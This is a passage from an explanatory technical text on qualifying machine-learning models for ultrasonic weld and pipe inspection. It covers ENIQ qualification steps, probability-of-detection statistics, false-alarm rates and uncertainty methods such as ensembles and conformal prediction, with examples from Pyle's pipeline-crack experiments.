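1. The developer freezes the model and records its version number. ENIQ doesn't expect a justification for every parameter. A second copy could keep learning from new inspections, but inspectors may not use its results until that version has passed qualification too.
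2. The developer writes the technical justification, which covers the choice of algorithm, the data, and any simulated or artificially altered examples. The data have to represent both the flaws in question and harmless indications, without a bias that could harm the results. Physical reasoning plays a smaller part than usual, for instance in arguing that simulated echoes resemble real ones. Most of the evidence comes from experiments.
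3. The developer uses separate datasets for training, for checking progress during development, and for measuring final performance. A developer who tries 50 versions and keeps the one with the best progress score has partly selected for luck, so only fresh data can show how good that version is.
4. The qualification body runs a blind trial, for which neither the model nor its developers have any information about the data. The body may require the model to find every flaw above a set size and to keep its sizing errors within set limits.

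Conventional qualification often tests the procedure in an open trial, in which the team knows about the flaws, and the people in a blind trial. ENIQ combines the two trials for a model because less depends on the operator. The combined trial should include the extra flaws described earlier that may be difficult for the model.

ENIQ also accepts that a plant may sometimes skip the trial, if the model has already worked in a similar setting and the plant can demonstrate that the data have not changed. Networks have responded to differences in image compression that people could hardly see, so an engineer's impression that two sets of data look alike is not enough to show that nothing has changed.

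ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) adds the machine-learning guidance to its list of recommended practices. It sets no separate requirements for models, but several of its general requirements are difficult for an opaque model to meet.

Under ENIQ's methodology, the technical justification should show that an inspection would have done as well on any other possible defect as on those in the test pieces. Physics can support that claim for an echo threshold, but much less so for a neural network. ENIQ also considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification unless it describes the decision steps in full detail. A network's weights specify every step, but not in a form that anyone can follow. ENIQ's stated worry is that results could depend too much on one expert's experience, which a frozen model avoids. A qualification body could therefore reasonably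 accept the exact version of the software in place of a description, though the methodology doesn't settle whether that is enough.

Combining the two trials has another drawback. In an open trial, the inspection team has to explain and justify its results in full to the qualification body, sometimes before learning where the flaws are. That explanation might reveal that the team found a flaw for the wrong reason. A model that found the flaw by relying on a shortcut would be credited with a correct detection without a similar check.

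ENIQ recommends time limits for inspectors' certificates, but a certificate for equipment or a procedure can stay valid indefinitely unless something changes. Technical changes must be submitted to the qualification body, and the plant should have the evidence updated if experience on site differs from the trial results. Even if a model is frozen, the parts it inspects age and the probes wear out, so a plant can't rely on the certificate alone.

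### The probability of detection

A trial that counts hits and misses can produce a curve of the probability of detection (POD) against flaw size. Engineers record a 1 for each flaw the model finds and a 0 for each one it misses. They then usually fit a logistic curve:

$$\text{POD}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln a)}}$$

Here $a$ is the flaw size, $\beta_0$ shifts the curve towards smaller or larger flaws, and $\beta_1$ controls how steeply it rises. The fitted values of $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are those that make the observed hits and misses most probable.

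Suppose the fit gives $\beta_0 = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 3$, with sizes in millimetres. The odds of detection are then simply $a^3$ to 1:

| Flaw size | Odds of detection | POD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 1 to 8 | 11% |
| 1 mm | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 mm | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 3 mm | 27 to 1 | 96% |
| 5 mm | 125 to 1 | 99% |

A POD of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 2.08 mm. Engineers call this size $a_{90}$.

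A different set of test flaws would have given a slightly different curve, so engineers also calculate a lower 95% confidence limit for the POD at each size. The size at which this limit reaches 90% is called $a_{90/95}$, and in this example it might be 2.6 mm. If engineers repeated the trial many times, $a_{90/95}$ would be at least as large as the true $a_{90}$ in about 95% of the trials. Using more test flaws brings the two sizes closer together.

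Such figures exist for neural networks. *Learning defects from aircraft NDT data* (Prakash, Nieberl and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Siljama and colleagues in which a convolutional network reached an $a_{90/95}$ of 2.1 mm on stainless steel.

The logistic curve assumes that larger flaws are always easier to find, but training a network does not guarantee this. The fitted curve could therefore hide a few misses among the largest, most dangerous flaws, so a qualification body should look at the individual misses as well as the curve.

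The curve also averages over all kinds of flaw of the same size, so it can hide a kind that the model never finds. A separate curve for each kind would reveal this, but each curve needs its own set of test flaws.

### Why 29 flaws?

Engineers can also test a single flaw size instead of estimating the full probability of detection (POD) curve. If a model detects 29 out of 29 independent flaws of that size, they have 95% confidence that its POD at that size is at least 90%.

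To see why, suppose the true POD were exactly 90%. The chance of 29 hits in a row would be

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

or just under 5%. With a lower POD, the chance would be smaller still. A model that doesn't reach 90% would therefore pass the test less than one time in 20. Twenty-eight hits are not quite enough, since $0.9^{28} \approx 0.052$.

If the model misses one flaw, it needs 45 hits out of 46 for the same confidence. To support a POD of 99%, it needs 299 hits out of 299. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is poor, because one with a true POD of 97% would find all 29 flaws only about 41% of the time.

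The calculation requires the 29 trials to be independent. With a frozen model, 29 copies of one scan amount to a single trial, and slightly altered copies are little better. The test flaws must also represent those in real parts, because detecting 29 drilled holes supports claims only about that kind of flaw.

Prakash and colleagues applied this test to a classifier for ultrasonic scans of panels from the Airbus A380. They had only 208 marked defects, too few to provide 29 independent ones at every size, so they made another 145 by rotating, skewing and mirroring images. The other 205 defects in the test apparently included images from the classifier's training set. The team concluded that the classifier detected defects of 20 pixels with the required probability and confidence. But a classifier should do well on its own training images and on altered copies of similar ones, so this result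 is weak evidence of how well it would work on new panels.

### Most alarms can be false

A high POD doesn't mean that most alarms are real. Suppose one part in 1,000 has a defect, and a model finds 90% of defective parts and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound ones. For 100,000 parts, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
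| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. In general, if $p$ is the share of defective parts, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-call rate, the share of real alarms is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Raising the detection rate to 99% would hardly change this, since only about 9% of alarms would be real. Halving the false-call rate to 0.5% instead would raise the share to about 15%.

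A model with these figures can still be very useful, because inspectors have to check 1,089 parts closely instead of 100,000. But they need to know in advance that only about 8% of the flagged parts are defective, or they may conclude after a few dozen false alarms that the model is broken.

The same figures show why ENIQ wants plants to monitor false calls. A factory that inspects 10,000 parts a month might usually get about 100 false calls. If a worn probe doubles that number, someone should notice within days. If the detection rate also falls from 90% to 60%, the model will find about six defective parts a month instead of nine, a difference that could easily be chance. A drop in false calls matters too, because poor contact between the probe and the metal could weaken every echo, causing the model to make fewer false calls and miss more cracks.

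Checking directly for misses is much harder. About one in 9,900 parts without an alarm is defective, so an auditor would have to re-inspect nearly 30,000 of them to have a 95% chance of including at least one missed defect. Plants can instead occasionally mix scans of known flaws into the ordinary data and count how many the model finds. This measures performance under current conditions, but again only on flaws that someone thought to include.

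### Warnings for individual parts

POD describes performance across many flaws. Several other methods try to warn an inspector that a particular result may be wrong.

The simplest is a calibrated confidence score. Suppose a model gives 100 indications a score of 0.98, but only 88 of them are real defects. Developers can correct this overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds behind each score by a number $T$. A score of 0.98 corresponds to log-odds of about 4. Dividing by $T = 2$ gives log-odds of about 2, or a score of 0.88. Developers choose $T$ using real data not used in training.

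An ensemble consists of several networks that developers train separately from different random starting weights. If the $m$ networks estimate a crack's size as $y_1$ to $y_m$, the ensemble reports their average $\mu$ and uses their spread $\sigma$ as a measure of uncertainty:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(y_i - \mu)^2}$$

Five networks might estimate one crack at 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 mm, and another at 1.8, 2.4, 3.0, 3.6 and 4.2 mm. Both averages are 3.0 mm, but the standard deviation is 0.06 mm for the first crack and 0.85 mm for the second, so an inspector should measure the second by another method. Training pushes the networks to agree on familiar data, but their different starting points are more likely to affect their estimates on unfamiliar data.

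Conformal prediction works with any model, however opaque. Suppose a plant uses its model to score 99 cracks that played no part in training, then flags everything that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of them. If a new crack comes from the same population as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. Only the ten lowest places lead to a miss, so the chance of missing it is at most 10%. To lower that limit to 1%, the plant would have to set its threshold at the lowest of the 99 scores. With fewer than 99 cracks, it could not guarantee 1% this way.

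This guarantee is an average over all cracks and all possible choices of the 99. A particular set of 99 may be misleading, and the model could miss every crack of a rare type and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee no longer applies if the new cracks come from a different population than the 99.

Finally, software can check whether each input lies in the operating domain, as EASA's monitoring objectives require. ENIQ's methodology provides a basis for this by requiring the developer to identify the parameters that significantly affect the result and the allowed range of each. But checking each range separately can miss untested combinations. If the trial included only thick walls with upright cracks and thin walls with tilted ones, a tilted crack in a thick wall would be within both ranges even though it had never been tested.

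Such a check also has a more basic limit. The software can measure the wall and read the probe's settings, but it can't check the type of a crack it hasn't found. A familiar part with an unfamiliar type of crack could therefore pass every check on the part and the equipment.

### What happened with pipeline cracks

Pyle, Wilcox and colleagues, in *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning applied to ultrasonic inline pipe inspection*, call the lack of uncertainty estimates a major barrier to qualifying machine-learning inspections. In the thesis described earlier, Pyle tested three ways of producing such estimates for crack sizes. The first used an ensemble of 60 networks. The second added constraints to those networks to make them less likely to give different images almost the same internal representation. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, ran a single network 200 times on each set of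 images, randomly switching off some of its units each time.

As before, the networks trained on simulated cracks, and the test used real slots in steel:

| Method | Typical sizing error | Correlation between stated uncertainty and actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.59 mm | 0.95 |
| Ensemble with constraints | 0.58 mm | 0.98 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67 mm | 0.84 |

The correlations compare the average uncertainty in groups of results with the spread of the errors in each group, and leave out the most uncertain tenth of the results. For both ensembles, higher stated uncertainty was a good sign of larger errors, but all three methods substantially underestimated the size of the errors. The ensembles' estimates had been about right on further simulated cracks, so a developer who tested only on simulations would have been far too confident. Pyle concluded that developers need real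 test flaws to correct the scale of the uncertainty estimates.

The most serious problem was that all 60 networks underestimated the longest slots, at 5 mm. Underestimating the largest cracks is the most dangerous mistake a sizing model can make. The networks had all learned from the same simulation, which assumed that the receiving sensors were far away compared with the size of the crack. That wasn't true at this length, so they all made the same error. The constrained ensemble gave these slots more uncertainty, on average, than 92% of the other slots, which might have alerted an inspector. But the stated uncertainty was still small compared with the errors, because disagreement between networks can't fully reveal a mistake they share.

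Pyle also tried 76 sets of images unlike anything in the training data, showing drilled holes, simulated cracks buried inside the wall, or no defect. The constrained ensemble did best, giving 60% of these cases a higher uncertainty than 90% of the ordinary slots, excluding the 5 mm ones. A plant that used this cut-off would refer one in ten ordinary results to a person and still accept 40% of the unfamiliar ones. The ensemble's uncertainty was lowest for a small drilled hole near the far wall, because its images looked most like those of a surface crack. A warning system is therefore weakest where an unfamiliar flaw resembles a familiar one, which may be harmless if both need the same repair but serious if they don't.

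The cut-off is difficult to choose. For the ordinary ensemble, a cut-off based on simulated cracks would have flagged almost all the real slots as unfamiliar, and inspectors would probably soon have ignored the warning. The constrained ensemble avoided this problem.

These results are from 2023 and concern one type of pipe inspection. Like Pyle's other experiments, they cover only sizing, so they don't help with missed cracks.

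### What testing leaves open

Critics of relying on tests can point out that any trial contains few flaws. If five properties of a crack affect detection (its height, tilt, depth, roughness and position in the weld) and each has four levels, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Testing 29 flaws for each combination would take almost 30,000 flaws. ENIQ acknowledges that realistic test pieces can usually replicate only a small fraction of the flaws that might occur. It considers qualification impossible if nobody can specify the type and position of the defects at all.

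Defenders of testing can answer that human inspectors also qualify on a small number of flaws. London would compare the model with the best available alternative, which was sometimes poor in the British trials described earlier. An explanation may not show how the model would treat untested cracks either. A heatmap covers only the crack it was made for, and it may misrepresent how the model judged even that one. Physical reasoning does extend to untested cracks, so the objection to testing is strongest where a plant could have used a readable physical criterion that performs about as well as the model.

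Cinà and colleagues reject the choice between testing and explanation. They argue that every model should be thoroughly evaluated by default, and that whether it also needs explanation depends on its use. They also point out that trials are slow and expensive, and that developers can discard a model beforehand if an explanation reveals that it relies on something implausible. For inspection, this is probably the best argument for combining testing with explanation, because a heatmap that highlights a lead letter costs far less than a set of cracked test pieces.

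Explainable models need their own tests, however. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations as different properties, so evidence for one can't replace evidence for the other. For example, a model with an excellent POD may produce unfaithful heatmaps. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and the accuracy of doctors who work with a model. The experiments with inspectors and clinicians support this claim only under some conditions.

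Critics also object that a POD of 90% means some misses are expected but doesn't explain any of them. If a missed crack causes an accident, the plant needs to know whether the miss was one of the expected 10% or whether the model never detects cracks of that kind. If it never detects them, every similar part that the model has passed needs another inspection.

Engineers can partly answer this with more tests on the frozen model. Suppose it missed a crack 6 mm high with a tilt of 15 degrees. They can simulate the same crack at tilts from 0 to 20 degrees and run the model on each version. If the score drops sharply above 12 degrees, they know which welds to inspect again, even if they can't say what happens inside the network. If the score hardly changes, they can vary the roughness or the grain of the metal instead. This approach works only if the simulation is accurate enough, which it wasn't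 for Pyle's 5 mm slots.
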